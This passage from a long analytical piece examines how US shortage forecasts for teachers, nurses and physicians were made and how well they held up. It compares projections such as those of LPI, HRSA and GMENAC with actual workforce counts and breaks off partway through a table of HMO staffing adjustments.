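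The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. The 109,000 is everyone teaching without full certification at one time, including people hired in earlier years, while the 112,000 is the shortfall in one year's hiring. LPI's estimated shortfalls for the three years to 2017–18 total 249,000, so the two figures are consistent only if most of the underqualified people hired to fill the gaps had already left or become certified, or if many of the posts stayed empty. The 109,000 excludes empty posts, as the authors note, and it also excludes canceled classes and increases in class size. The count supports the claim that schools were struggling to find qualified teachers, but it doesn't confirm the size of the projected gap.

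Two weeks after the report, the same authors also cautioned that "projections are not destiny" (Darling-Hammond, Sutcher and Carver-Thomas, 2016). They explained that the report's title had a question mark because policy could change the outcome, and they expected reports of vacancies to draw more people into teaching. That is a fair description of a projection, but it is hard to reconcile with later citing the outcome as evidence that the projection was accurate.

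*Disproving the prophets of teacher shortages* (NCTQ, 2017) declared the opposite, citing a federal survey in which the number of public school teachers grew by 400,000, or 13 percent, in four years while the number of pupils grew 2 percent. NCES's regular series, which uses counts reported by the states, shows the number of teachers growing only 1.5 percent over the same four years, slightly slower than the number of pupils. Even if the survey was right, a larger workforce wouldn't disprove a shortage of qualified teachers, because teachers with emergency permits are counted too. NCTQ itself listed emergency certification among the possible reasons for the growth.

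Since then, public school enrollment has fallen short of what LPI expected. It peaked at 50.8 million in fall 2019 and was 49.4 million two years later. In its 2022 edition, NCES projected 48.2 million for fall 2025, compared with LPI's 53 million. The number of pupils per teacher did fall to 15.4, close to what LPI had assumed, but mostly because there were fewer pupils.

Yet the count of underqualified teachers is higher than ever. In its 2025 tally, LPI counted about 411,500 teaching posts that were vacant or held by someone not fully certified, or 1 in 8, according to ForwardEd (2026). That is nearly four times the 2017 estimate, but the 2017 figure left out vacancies, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the number has grown. The underqualified teachers in the 2017 count also ranged widely, from interns completing their training while they taught to people with no training at all.

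### Why the number of teachers is easier to project

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) has a good record of projecting the total number of teachers. *Projections of Education Statistics to 2030*, which draws on 29 past editions, reports a mean absolute percentage error for public school teachers of 0.7 percent one year out, 1.3 percent two years out, 2.7 percent five years out and 6.6 percent ten years out. In an earlier check of 17 editions, NCES found errors of 1.0, 1.5, 2.7 and 6.1 percent over the same periods, so the record has been fairly stable.

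These forecasts are accurate partly because teacher numbers are fairly easy to predict. Most of the children who will be in school five years from now have already been born, and NCES's ten-year error for public enrollment is only 2.5 percent. Most of next year's teachers are already teaching. The number of teaching jobs depends on budgets, which rarely change much in a single year, and NCES bases its projections on enrollment and state education revenue. It doesn't need to predict how many people want to teach or whether those hired are qualified.

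The table compares two editions of the NCES projections with a naive baseline, which assumes that the number of public school teachers stays at the last actual count. The comparison helps show how much of the accuracy NCES can take credit for.

| Edition | Target | Projected teachers | Actual teachers | NCES error (%) | No-change error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Fall 2017 | 3,199,000 | 3,170,000 | +0.9 | −2.1 |
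| 2013 | Fall 2021 | 3,335,000 | 3,214,000 | +3.8 | −3.5 |
| 2015 | Fall 2017 | 3,141,000 | 3,170,000 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| 2015 | Fall 2021 | 3,237,000 | 3,214,000 | +0.7 | −3.1 |

NCES beat the baseline in three of four cases, and the baseline was never off by more than 3.5 percent. NCES's best result, the 2015 edition's forecast for fall 2021, was partly luck. That edition overestimated the number of pupils by 3 percent because NCES couldn't have foreseen the pandemic, but schools kept most of their teachers anyway.

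NCES's projections of next year's total number of teachers have its smallest average error, 0.7 percent, but that is still about 22,000 teachers. The whole error carries over into the estimate of how many teachers schools need to hire, where it equals about 10 percent of a year's hires and a third of the shortage that LPI estimated for 2015–16. The forecaster also has to estimate the rates at which teachers leave, enter and return, each with its own error. Longer projections of the total aren't especially steady. In 2022, NCES projected 3.0 million public school teachers for 2030, and a year later it raised that to 3.19 million.

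### The warnings of the 1980s

Much of this dispute had already taken place thirty years earlier. In 1987 the National Education Association (NEA), a teachers' union, announced a severe shortage and projected that by 1993 the need for new teachers would exceed the number of new teaching graduates by 37 percent. The NEA actually compared all hires with new graduates, which Aldeman later accused LPI of doing.

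*Is There a Teacher Shortage?* (Olson and Rodman, 1987) reported that former teachers, whom that comparison left out, made up more than half of the "new" hires in some states. In Connecticut, 76 percent of new hires had taught before. The federal statistics center expected schools to hire about 200,000 teachers a year, and at that rate a gap of 37 percent implies about 146,000 graduates. If former teachers took half the jobs, schools would need only 100,000 graduates. Even if only 75 percent of graduates went into teaching, about 110,000 would be available, enough to eliminate the shortage. The center decided to stop publishing its projections of teaching graduates because people kept mistaking them for the whole supply.

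Forecasters also disagreed about the rate at which teachers left. The federal center used a 6 percent rate from 1969. Darling-Hammond, then at the RAND Corporation, preferred BLS's figure of about 9 percent. She estimated that schools would have to hire 1.5 million teachers by 1992–93, while the center expected 1 million. BLS itself used the 6 percent rate in its forecast and concluded that no shortage would develop. One of its economists, Daniel Hecker, argued that many former teachers would return and that any college graduate could earn a teaching certificate within a year. Darling-Hammond replied that there were no data on how many would return. A National Academy of Sciences panel judged existing estimates of teacher supply too inaccurate to use even in the short run.

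Schools found the teachers they needed, and no shortfall close to 37 percent appeared. Between fall 1987 and fall 1993, the number of public school teachers rose 10 percent, from 2,279,000 to 2,504,000, while enrollment rose 9 percent.

LPI argues that filling posts doesn't prove there was no shortage. It says that schools got through the early 1980s by hiring untrained people, that training programs did so by lowering their standards, and that the market recovered only after average salaries nearly doubled between 1980 and 1990. That increase seems to be before inflation, but it was still a large real raise even though prices rose by nearly 60 percent over the decade. The argument is plausible, so the NEA's warning could have been partly right about qualified teachers, but the evidence on qualifications was too poor to check this. In one survey of the time, administrators reported that 96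 percent of teachers were fully certified in their main field, while in an NEA survey about 8 percent of teachers said they were not fully certified for their subjects or had been hired on emergency certificates. By comparison, LPI's figure of 109,000 for 2017 is 3.4 percent of teachers.

The Hamilton Project counted news mentions of "teacher shortages" over more than three decades and found that they rise when the economy expands and fall in downturns. A shortage projection made during an expansion is therefore likely to reach a receptive audience, whatever its quality.

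### What a national total hides

In a national total, a surplus of elementary teachers offsets a shortage of special education teachers, even though a school can't simply use one in place of the other. A Massachusetts projection likewise found an overall surplus, including more than 1,000 extra general education teachers, but shortages equal to 3 percent of the special education workforce and 9 percent of teachers who work with English learners. In Oklahoma, projected demand for 2015 to 2020 exceeded supply by only about 320 teachers a year, yet emergency credentials had grown from 98 in 2010–11 to more than 900 in 2015–16 because the shortages were in particular subjects and in the south of the state.

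The subjects in which states report teacher shortages have barely changed in decades. In 2017–18, 47 states reported a shortage in mathematics, 46 in special education and 43 in science. Bellwether (2019) found special education, mathematics, science and English as a second language among the subjects many states report most often. These lists show where shortages are but not how large they are, since a state that lacks ten physics teachers and a state that lacks a thousand each count once.

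Teacher shortages depend as much on a school's poverty as on the subject. In LPI's 2016 brief, 90 percent of high-poverty schools were struggling to find qualified special education teachers, compared with half of all schools. Schools with the largest shares of minority pupils had nearly four times as many uncertified teachers as those with the smallest. Most teachers work within 15 miles of their hometown, according to the Center for American Progress, so unemployed elementary teachers in one city do little to relieve a shortage in a rural district three states away.

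The Learning Policy Institute accepted Goldhaber's point that the country has fifty separate teacher labor markets. It defended its national figure by arguing that a quarter of teachers move between states during their careers, and that many quit when they do because their licenses and pensions don't transfer. That supports a national policy on licenses, but it doesn't justify trusting a single national gap, which subtracts surpluses from shortages even where the surplus teachers can't fill the vacant jobs. Someone judging a teacher projection should ask for the gap in each subject and state, and add up the shortages without subtracting the surpluses.

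Even a local shortage can be hard to interpret when it shrinks. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, started the 2015–16 school year with about 1,000 vacancies and the next one with nearly 700 fewer. In that time the district raised starting pay and advertised to teachers in Chicago, California, New York and Pennsylvania, and the state eased its certification rules. Some of the teachers the district recruited presumably left vacancies elsewhere, and some new hires may not have met the old rules.

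## Check the assumed entrants and workload: nurse forecasts

Since 2002 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) has projected a US shortage of about 800,000 registered nurses, a shortage of more than 1 million, a surplus of 340,000, a shortage of 338,000 and, in December 2025, a shortage of 109,000. Much of this movement comes from HRSA's assumptions about how many people enter nursing each year and how many nurses a given number of patients needs.

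### How the projections changed

The table shows the last target year in six of HRSA's editions. All figures are FTEs, and negative gaps are surpluses.

| Published | Target year | Supply | Demand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 2020 | about 2,000,000 | about 2,800,000 | about 800,000 |
| September 2004 | 2020 | 1,808,000 | 2,824,900 | 1,016,900 |
| December 2014 | 2025 | 3,849,000 | 3,509,000 | −340,000 |
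| November 2022 | 2035 | 3,905,950 | 3,889,770 | −16,180 |
| March 2024 | 2036 | 3,421,640 | 3,759,610 | 337,970 |
| December 2025 | 2038 | 3,509,970 | 3,618,930 | 108,960 |

HRSA's 1996 projections pointed to a shortage starting around 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Shortage of Registered Nurses*. In 2002 HRSA concluded that the shortage had already begun. It estimated a shortfall of 110,000 nurses, or 6 percent of demand, in 2000 and projected that this would reach 29 percent by 2020, because demand would grow 40 percent over the twenty years and supply only 6 percent.

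In the 2004 edition, HRSA projected almost the same growth in demand, 41 percent, but a 4 percent fall in supply. The change in the supply projection explains nearly 90 percent of the increase in the projected shortage. The number of graduates from US nursing programs had dropped from 83,000 in 1998 to 71,100 in 2000, and HRSA assumed that nursing would keep attracting the same share of women aged 20 to 44. The Census Bureau expected little growth in that group, so HRSA projected 72,400 graduates in 2020, close to the low reached in 2000.

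In the 2004 edition, HRSA also assumed that hospitals, nursing homes, doctors' offices and home health agencies would all use more nurses per patient or visit by 2020, with the largest increase, 34 percent, in home health. At 2000 staffing levels, projected demand in 2020 would have been about 310,000 nurses lower. HRSA also judged that hospitals in 1996 wanted 7 percent more nurses than they employed, because managed care had pressured them to cut staff. This adjustment added roughly another 100,000. Together, the two assumptions account for about 40 percent of the projected shortage of 1 million.

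HRSA changed both assumptions in *The Future of the Nursing Workforce* (2014). The annual number of new graduates had more than doubled, from 68,759 in 2001 to 155,098 in 2013, and HRSA assumed that about 150,000 would continue to enter each year. It therefore projected 1.95 million entrants by 2025, against 1 million nurses leaving. It also held staffing patterns constant at 2012 levels and assumed that supply equaled demand in that year, which removed the starting shortage it had previously counted. It projected that demand would grow 21 percent by 2025 and supply 33 percent.

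The surplus of 340,000 depended heavily on the number of graduates. HRSA calculated that 126,000 to 133,000 graduates a year would meet demand. If graduations fell by 10 percent and nurses retired two years earlier, the surplus would become a shortage of 86,000. A 10 percent fall was quite possible, since HRSA noted that declines of up to 25 percent had followed periods of rapid growth since the 1980s.

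Campaign for Action's *Projecting RN Supply "Not for the Faint-Hearted"* (2017) describes a 2017 edition of HRSA's projections that still showed a surplus of almost 300,000 nurses by 2030. HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2020-2035* (2022), which started from 2020 data, instead projected shortages of 78,610 in 2025 and 63,720 in 2030, followed by a tiny surplus in 2035.

Sixteen months later, HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2021-2036* (2024) replaced that tiny surplus with a 9 percent shortage. Projected demand was 130,000 lower than in the previous edition, which by itself would have enlarged the surplus, but projected supply was 484,000 lower. HRSA's stated assumption in both editions was that historical patterns of graduation, leaving and participation would continue. The historical data changed, however, because the starting year moved from 2020 to 2021, when the number of employed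 nurses fell by about 100,000, the largest one-year drop since 1980. HRSA warned that the pandemic might have distorted the data. The pandemic probably lowered the supply projection, although the briefs do not give a breakdown.

The projected shortage has shrunk in each edition since then. In the edition that runs to 2037, HRSA projected a shortage of 10 percent in 2027, according to AONL's *HRSA predicts nursing shortage through 2037*, and of 6 percent, or 207,980 nurses, in 2037, according to the recruitment company Vivian Health. The December 2025 edition projects a shortage of 3 percent in 2038. If its figures are interpolated to 2036, they can be compared directly with the March 2024 edition. Supply in 2036 is almost identical in the two, at about 3.41 and 3.42 million, while demand is about 200,000 lower in the newer one, so the smaller projected shortage comes almost entirely from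 lower demand. HRSA's brief does not explain this reduction and repeats the sentence about historical patterns of attrition, graduation and participation.

State projections are even less stable. In 2014 HRSA projected that New Jersey would have a surplus of 20,900 nurses in 2025. In its March 2024 edition it projected a 25 percent shortage for the state in 2036. By December 2025 New Jersey was no longer among the ten states with the largest projected shortages, the smallest of which was 8 percent.

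### How the 2020 and 2025 projections turned out

The best count to score forecasts for 2020 against is the 3.19 million full-time-equivalent (FTE) nurses working in 2019. Auerbach, Buerhaus and colleagues (2024) report this figure in *Projecting the Future Registered Nurse Workforce After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Employment fell by only 46,000 over the next two years, so using the 2019 figure as the actual value for 2020 makes little difference.

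| Projection for 2020 | FTE nurses | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRSA supply, 2002 edition | 2.00 million | −37 |
| HRSA supply, 2004 edition | 1.81 million | −43 |
| HRSA demand, 2004 edition | 2.82 million | −11 |
| HRSA supply, 2004 edition, with 90 percent more graduates | 2.74 million | −14 |
| Baseline: nurses grow as fast as the population | 2.23 million | −30 |
| Baseline: growth of 1982–2001 continues | 3.6 million | +13 |

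Both naive baselines beat HRSA's supply projections. The population baseline uses HRSA's own 2002 forecast of 18 percent population growth. The trend baseline uses only the nursing workforce's growth from 1.1 million in 1982 to just under 2 million in 2001.

The demand projection was also too low, which is more surprising. HRSA wrote in 2004 that its supply and demand figures would "most likely bound the range" of actual employment, because a growing shortage would raise supply, lower demand, or both. But actual employment exceeded the projected demand by about 365,000 nurses. HRSA's count differs slightly from that of Auerbach and colleagues, because HRSA counted every part-time nurse as half an FTE while they divided weekly hours by 40. Raising HRSA's figures by 5 percent, roughly the difference between the two counts around 2000, still leaves its projected demand 7 percent below actual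 employment.

The common defense of the 2004 projection, that its warning helped bring students into nursing, can explain only part of the supply error. HRSA had tested the effect of 90 percent more graduates, or about 137,000 a year, and nursing schools passed that number in 2010. Even if schools had produced that many graduates from the start, supply in HRSA's model would have reached only 2.74 million. HRSA estimated that retiring four years later would add another 158,000 nurses, and nurses did retire later than forecasters expected. The defense can't explain the demand error, because a warning about a shortage doesn't cause employers to want more nurses.

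Any score for HRSA's 2014 projections for 2025 is provisional, because the count by Auerbach and colleagues ends in October 2023, at 3.37 million FTEs. Growth rates are a fairer test than levels, since HRSA started from 2.9 million nurses in 2012 and a related count was only 2.74 million in 2013. The workforce grew 23 percent from 2013 to 2023. HRSA's projected pace implies ten-year growth of 24 percent in supply and 16 percent in demand.

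So HRSA got the growth of supply nearly right, and employers hired almost all of the extra nurses. If demand had grown as slowly as HRSA projected, employers would have hired far fewer, leaving a visible surplus. HRSA had cautioned that its demand figure might be too low because it left out new nursing roles in prevention and coordination. The supply projection looks slightly more accurate than it was, because the 2023 count includes advanced-practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, whom HRSA excluded and whose numbers have grown much faster than those of other nurses.

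Nurses' pay does not suggest a large surplus or shortage. Their average hourly wage rose 15.8 percent between 2018–19 and 2022–23, slightly less than consumer prices. Hospitals did report shortages in those years, which may be partly because nurses chose jobs elsewhere. The number of nurses working in hospitals rose 1.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent in other settings.

The 2022 edition probably overestimated the supply of nurses in 2025. It projected 3.38 million, not counting those in advanced practice. The household survey found an average of 3.06 million such nurses in 2022 and 2023, and HRSA put the 2026 figure at 3.04 million in its next edition.

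### The cohort model

Peter Buerhaus, Douglas Staiger and David Auerbach have forecast the supply of nurses with a different method since 2000. HRSA starts from one year's workforce and adds graduates. These researchers instead follow people born in the same year, a birth cohort, through their working lives. The formula has three parts:

FTE nurses of a given age = people of that age × cohort effect × age effect

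The cohort effect measures how likely people born in a given year are to work as nurses, compared with people born in other years. It reflects influences such as which careers were open to women when they were choosing one. The age effect describes how much nursing work a typical cohort does at each age. It is low in the early twenties, peaks in the late forties at roughly twice the level at age 26, and falls as retirement nears.

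The researchers first divide the number of FTE nurses of each age from 23 to 69 in each survey year by the number of people of that age. The 2024 version covers 47 ages and 41 years, which gives 1,927 observations. They then take logarithms, which turns the product of the age and cohort effects into a sum, and estimate both effects by analysis of variance. To forecast, they multiply each cohort's effect by the effect for the age it will have reached and by the projected population of that age, then add up the results for all ages.

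Suppose the cohort born in one year supplies 30,000 full-time-equivalent nurses at age 26. The age effect implies that it will supply about 60,000 in its late forties. If the next cohort supplies 39,000 at 26, the forecast for its late forties is 78,000. A few years of data on young nurses therefore determine the forecast for decades.

The method needs many years of data because one year can mislead. In 2013 there were about as many nurses in their twenties as in 1983, but nearly seven times as many in their sixties. Most of the difference came from the large baby boom cohorts, who had entered nursing at record rates and were growing old, but a naive model might wrongly imply that nurses had become more likely to work in old age (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2015, *Will the RN Workforce Weather the Retirement of the Baby Boomers?*). When the researchers tested their model on data up to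 1988, it forecast that the workforce would grow 43 percent by 1998, compared with an actual 35 percent, and correctly showed it aging.

A projection made in 2000 had the nursing workforce peaking at roughly 2.1 million around 2013 and then shrinking, leaving a shortage of nearly 30 percent by 2025. The actual workforce in 2013 was 2.74 million, so the projection was 23 percent too low.

The error came from the cohort effects, which measure how likely people born in a given year were to become nurses. That likelihood peaked for people born in 1955 and was about 20 percent lower for those born in the 1960s and 1970s. The forecast assumed that later cohorts would resemble these smaller ones, which would have to replace the retiring baby boomers. But the data had no record of people who turned 23 after 2000, and by 2020 they would make up every nurse under about 43. The likelihood rose sharply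 starting with people born around 1980, and by the 2015 paper it was more than 30 percent above the 1955 peak for the newest cohorts.

Auerbach and colleagues attribute the surge to two recessions and to national campaigns promoting nursing as a career, and they think the earlier shortage forecasts probably contributed. They also found that nurses were entering the profession later and retiring later than their predecessors, so they added separate age effects for ages below 30 among people born after 1964 and above 50 among people born after 1940.

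With these changes, they projected in 2015 that there would be 2.96 million FTE nurses in 2020, 3.14 million in 2025 and 3.38 million in 2030. Compared with HRSA's demand projection, this supply left a shortage of 128,000 in 2025, where HRSA had found a surplus of 340,000. They traced the difference to the number of new nurses each year. HRSA had used the number of first-time takers of the licensing exam, about 150,000 a year, while their own model implied 100,000 to 120,000.

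They supported this with a simple test. Between 2007 and 2013 the workforce grew by 350,000 while nearly 270,000 nurses retired, so about 620,000 FTE nurses must have entered, compared with the cohort model's estimate of 580,000. About 850,000 people had taken the nurse licensing exam for the first time, but many young nurses work part time or not at all. Scaling down HRSA's 1.95 million entrants by the ratio of 620,000 to 850,000 would have turned its surplus into a shortage of nearly 190,000.

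Auerbach and colleagues had the better argument about entry into nursing, but their forecast was less accurate than HRSA's. The workforce passed their figure for 2025 by 2019 and essentially reached their figure for 2030 in 2023. HRSA's projected growth rate was closer, probably because its overcount of entrants in 2014 offset later increases that neither team foresaw. The number of US-trained people taking the licensing exam for the first time rose from 154,000 in 2016 to 185,000 in 2021. When Auerbach and colleagues later tested the cohort model using data only up to 2012, they again found that the workforce grew faster than forecast, mostly because more people entered nursing education and nurses in their sixties worked more than expected.

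The researchers kept revising the forecast upward. HealthDay's *Increase in growth rate of nurses set to drop to 1.3 percent* (2017) reported their estimate that millennials had been nearly twice as likely as baby boomers to become nurses, though entry seemed to have leveled off. They now forecast 4.56 million FTE nurses in 2035. That implies about 4 million in 2030, roughly a fifth above the 2015 projection for that year. The pandemic had little effect on the forecast. It was 4.64 million with data up to 2019, and would have been 4.46 million with data up to 2021, when employment was at its low.

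The current version still assumes that future cohorts will be as likely to become nurses as the latest five were on average, but it now adjusts for applications to nursing school. In the past, a 10 percent rise in applicants over three years was associated with cohorts about 3 percent larger than expected. The forecast now starts from a period of very high entry, so the risk is that it will be too high. About 26 percent of the nurses forecast for 2035 will be under 35, and almost none of them are in the data yet. If entry fell by 25 percent, as it has before, the forecast would be about 300,000 nurses too high, or 6 to 7 percent. The 2000 projection for 2013, which also looked 13 years ahead, had a much larger error of 23 percent. Entry changed far more in that period, when the propensity to become a nurse rose from about 20 percent below the 1955 peak to more than 30 percent above it.

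Other researchers made a similar error with a different method. *United States Registered Nurse Workforce Report Card and Shortage Forecast*, by Juraschek, Zhang and colleagues, projected a shortage of 918,232 nurses by 2030. It assumed that the share of each ten-year age group working as nurses would stay at its 2000 to 2009 level. This treated the small cohorts of nurses born in the 1960s and 1970s as typical for people in their thirties and forties, just as much larger cohorts were about to reach those ages.

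### Workload in South Korean forecasts

The effect of the workload assumption is hard to isolate in the US record because other things also changed between editions. South Korean researchers often ran the same forecast with several workload assumptions, which makes the comparison easier. Jeong (2024), in *Forecast accuracy of demand for registered nurses and its determinants*, scored 196 forecasts of nurse demand from 12 studies that began between 1991 and 2014. The forecasts fall into 105 series, each containing one study's forecasts under one set of assumptions.

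All 12 studies projected the number of patients and divided it by the number one nurse can care for in a day. Some used the actual ratio at the time, typically 4 to 5.5 inpatients per nurse. Others used the 2.5 in South Korean medical law, and others a patient classification system, which sets staffing by how much care patients need and usually came to about 1.5. With 100,000 inpatients, the projected demand is 20,000 nurses at 5 inpatients per nurse, 40,000 at 2.5, and about 67,000 at 1.5.

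Jeong compared the forecasts with the number of nurses that hospitals and clinics employed. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 34.8 percent on average and the median was 20.3 percent, with a range from 0.2 to 191.3. It varied greatly with the workload assumption:

| Workload assumption | Series | MAPE, all studies (%) | MAPE, studies from 1991–2000 (%) | MAPE, studies from 2001–2015 (%) |
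|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 75 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| Legal standard | 23 | 69.0 | 55.0 | 76.5 |
| Patient classification | 7 | 114.6 | 111.0 | 136.5 |

Two studies with the same lead researcher supplied about 65 percent of the series, including 60 of the 75 that used the current workload. The 16.9 percent therefore mostly describes one researcher's forecasts over a few years. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures because the order is the same in the older studies, which those two did not affect.

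The error also grew with the horizon, though less clearly. It averaged 20.3 percent up to five years ahead, 58.5 percent for six to ten years, 49.5 percent for 11 to 15 and 78.4 percent for 16 to 20. All 68 series of up to five years come from the same two studies. All 11 series of 16 to 20 years come from studies made before 2001, which were more likely to use the legal standard or patient classification. Some of the apparent effect of time therefore comes from the workload assumptions. Within the older studies, the differences between horizons were not statistically significant.

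The choice of trend line for patient numbers mattered much less, as did the choice between 255 and 265 working days a year, which changes demand by only 4 percent. Researchers who were nurses had larger errors than those who were not (72.1 percent compared with 26.6), but only the nurses had used patient classification, and the difference in errors disappeared when Jeong compared studies from the same period. The difference is therefore weak evidence of bias.

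A forecast based on the legal standard arguably measures need, meaning the number of nurses hospitals would require if they followed the standard. Most hospitals didn't follow it, so it's a little unfair to score the forecast against the number of nurses they chose to hire. The forecast becomes misleading when a government treats it as demand. Jeong found that forecasts using the current workload gave a mix of shortages and surpluses, while those using the legal standard gave only shortages, and suggests that the legal-standard forecasts helped justify larger nursing school quotas. More graduates do not make hospitals hire to the standard, and by 2020, 27 percent of South Korea's 391,000 nurses were not working. A government that wants the legal ratio would do better to enforce it and then plan the number of graduates to match.

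Whether a projection can serve as a forecast of demand therefore depends on where its workload figure comes from. It can if the forecaster measured the figure, but a figure prescribed by a law or an expert panel works only if someone will pay for that level of staffing. The rising ratios HRSA used in 2004 fall somewhere in between, because HRSA estimated them from differences between states in the late 1990s and then projected them twenty years ahead.

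### Entry and workload in the current US projection

HRSA now projects a nursing shortage so small that a modest error in the assumed number of new nurses would erase it. The December 2025 edition uses data up to 2023 and assumes that historical graduation patterns will continue. But the number of newly licensed nurses rose 27.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to HRSA's *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025). Part of that increase may be temporary. The pass rate on the licensing exam fell from 88 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2022 and then recovered, so some people who would otherwise have qualified earlier probably qualified in 2023 and 2024.

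Even a much smaller increase would matter if it lasted. Around 150,000 US-trained people passed the exam in 2022. If 10 percent more than that passed every year, about 225,000 extra nurses would enter over 15 years, before subtracting those who leave. That is about twice the projected shortage of 108,960.

Workload is harder to check, because a measured workload can also go out of date. Nurse practitioners, who can diagnose and treat patients, are the clearest example. HRSA projects a supply of 766,260 in 2038, which is 175 percent of the projected demand of 437,330. A model that starts from today's division of work between doctors and nurse practitioners will project a surplus whenever the number of nurse practitioners grows quickly. Employers have so far kept hiring them. The number of advanced-practice nurses at work, most of them nurse practitioners, rose 18 percent between 2018–19 and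 2022–23, compared with 5 percent for other registered nurses.

In its 2022 edition, HRSA suggested that rural areas may already rely more on nurse practitioners because they are short of doctors. If other areas do the same, demand for nurse practitioners will be higher than HRSA projects. In July 2026, a team at Columbia Nursing used a cohort-based model to forecast that the number of nurse practitioners would be growing by 11 percent a year by 2030. The team's results differ from HRSA's because of the modeling approach, and the team expects nurse practitioners to help fill gaps in care as the population ages.

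## Check the demand estimate: physician forecasts

In 1994 the Council on Graduate Medical Education (COGME), which advises the US government on training doctors, projected that the country would have 298 doctors per 100,000 people in 2020. The council thought this was far too many and wanted to hold the ratio at 242. Ten years later the Center for Health Workforce Studies (2004) prepared new projections for the council and again arrived at 298 per 100,000 in 2020, but projected a shortage of about 85,000 doctors. Although the two ratios may not count doctors the same way, the main change was in how many doctors the council thought the country would need.

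Physician planners compare the supply of doctors with a number they call the requirement, which can measure either demand or need. Since 1980 they have estimated it in three main ways: by asking panels of experts, by applying the staffing levels of managed-care plans to the whole country, and by extrapolating from economic growth. The resulting forecasts have ranged from a surplus of 165,000 doctors to a shortage of 200,000.

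### Why the supply projections came close

Green, Dodoo and colleagues compared three old projections for 2000 with the actual number of doctors, counted by each study's definition, in *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (2004). The errors here are percentages of the actual number.

| Projection | Projected for 2000 | Actual in 2000 | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee, 1980 | 643,000 | 674,000 | −4.6 |
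| American Medical Association, 1988 | 633,000 | 654,000 | −3.2 |
| COGME, 1994 | 550,000 | 574,000 | −4.2 |

The actual numbers differ mainly because the sources counted residents, who are doctors in postgraduate training, differently. The 1980 committee counted each one as about a third of a doctor, the American Medical Association counted them in full, and COGME left them out.

An error below 5 percent after twenty years is very good. The number of doctors in direct patient care rose 78 percent between 1981 and 2001, while the population grew by about a quarter. A forecast that assumed a constant number of doctors per person would have been about 30 percent too low.

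The supply of doctors is easier to project than the supply of nurses because doctors train for years and seldom leave before retirement. Most of the people who would practice in 1990 were already practicing or in training when the 1980 committee made its forecast. Medical school and residency places also limit how many can enter.

The committee was also a little lucky. It assumed that medical schools would take in 18,151 students a year, that osteopathic schools would take in 1,868, and that 4,100 foreign-trained doctors a year would start residencies, for a total of about 24,100 entrants. In 2000 the actual figures were about 15,800, 2,300 and 5,200, according to the Center for Health Workforce Studies. The total was still about 23,300 because additional osteopaths and foreign-trained doctors made up for most of the shortfall in medical graduates.

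### Need as judged by expert panels

The Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) first met in 1977, after the government had encouraged medical schools to expand for more than a decade. Jacoby, who had directed the federal office that staffed the committee, describes its method in *Physician Manpower* (1981). GMENAC decided to estimate how many doctors were required from people's need for care, leaving out conditions that clear up without treatment and those for which people rarely seek care. It rejected a projection based on how often people already saw doctors. Many experts thought the country had enough doctors, and a model that started from current use would have confirmed their view automatically.

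Sixteen panels of experts, one for each specialty studied, supplied the numbers. For each condition they judged how many people required care, what share of them would see that specialty, how many visits a year they should have, and how many of those visits a nurse practitioner or another non-physician could handle. They used a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates in rounds until they approach agreement. The general internal medicine panel worked through about 400 categories of disease. For one condition, the calculation was roughly:

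Doctors required = people who need care × share who see this specialty × visits per person × share of visits only a doctor can handle ÷ visits one doctor handles in a year

Suppose a million people need care for a condition, 60 percent of them see the specialty, each of those patients should have three visits a year, and doctors must handle 80 percent of the visits. That is 1.44 million doctor visits a year. If each doctor handles 4,800 a year, the country needs 300 doctors. If the panel decides on four visits a year instead of three, the country needs 400.

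GMENAC put the total requirement for 2000 at 498,250 doctors and the supply at 642,950, a surplus of about 145,000, or 29 percent. According to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*, the committee expected a surplus of that size only if the government didn't intervene early and strongly.

The committee had some evidence of how uncertain the requirement was. Consultants took the rates of surgery in ten hospital areas of Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont and applied them to the whole country. The lowest local rates implied a need for 17,800 surgeons in seven specialties and the highest implied 37,800, while the panels had estimated 30,000. GMENAC also regarded a specialty as near balance if its supply was between 80 and 120 percent of the requirement. Under that rule, its projected 1990 surplus of 70,000 doctors, 15 percent of the requirement, would have counted as near balance.

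About 674,000 doctors were active in 2000, so patients, insurers and employers were paying for at least that many. The requirement of 498,250 was therefore at least 26 percent too low as a forecast of demand, compared with an error of 4.6 percent in the supply forecast. The panels had set their norms before statins or coronary stents came into use. GMENAC had judged that one cardiologist could serve 31,400 people, but by 2004 the country had one for every 13,200.

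GMENAC's defenders can reply that it estimated need, which can be lower than demand. Doctors also influence how much care their patients use, so extra doctors may stay busy without improving anyone's health. This argument has some support. In 1996 an Institute of Medicine committee found no firm evidence that very large numbers of doctors reduce costs or improve access or quality. A 2002 study found that places with many primary care doctors, such as Miami, did no better on mortality or patient satisfaction. The defense may be right about health, but it makes the surplus nearly impossible to observe. A student who took the projection as a warning about jobs would have been misled.

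The panels found that the country needed more psychiatrists than it had, but GMENAC did not believe the country could employ that many, because patients gave psychiatric care low priority and insurance paid too little for it. An estimate of need can therefore be too low as a forecast of demand in one specialty and too high in another.

### Staffing ratios from managed-care plans

Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are insurance plans that provide care through their own network of doctors and limit visits to specialists. In the early 1990s they appeared to offer a more objective standard than expert opinion, because they were already caring for millions of people with relatively few doctors. Forecasters could calculate how many doctors the country would need if the rest of it adopted HMO staffing levels.

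Green and colleagues describe the best-known study of this kind, by the health policy researcher Jonathan Weiner in 1994. Weiner took the number of doctors per member in HMOs and adjusted it for the ways in which members differ from the whole population:

| Adjustment | Factor |
|---|---|
| Age and sex of the population | 1.08 |
| People on Medicaid and without insurance | 1.04 |
| Care that members get outside the plan | 1.10 |
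| Lower productivity of doctors employed by HMOs | 0.85 |

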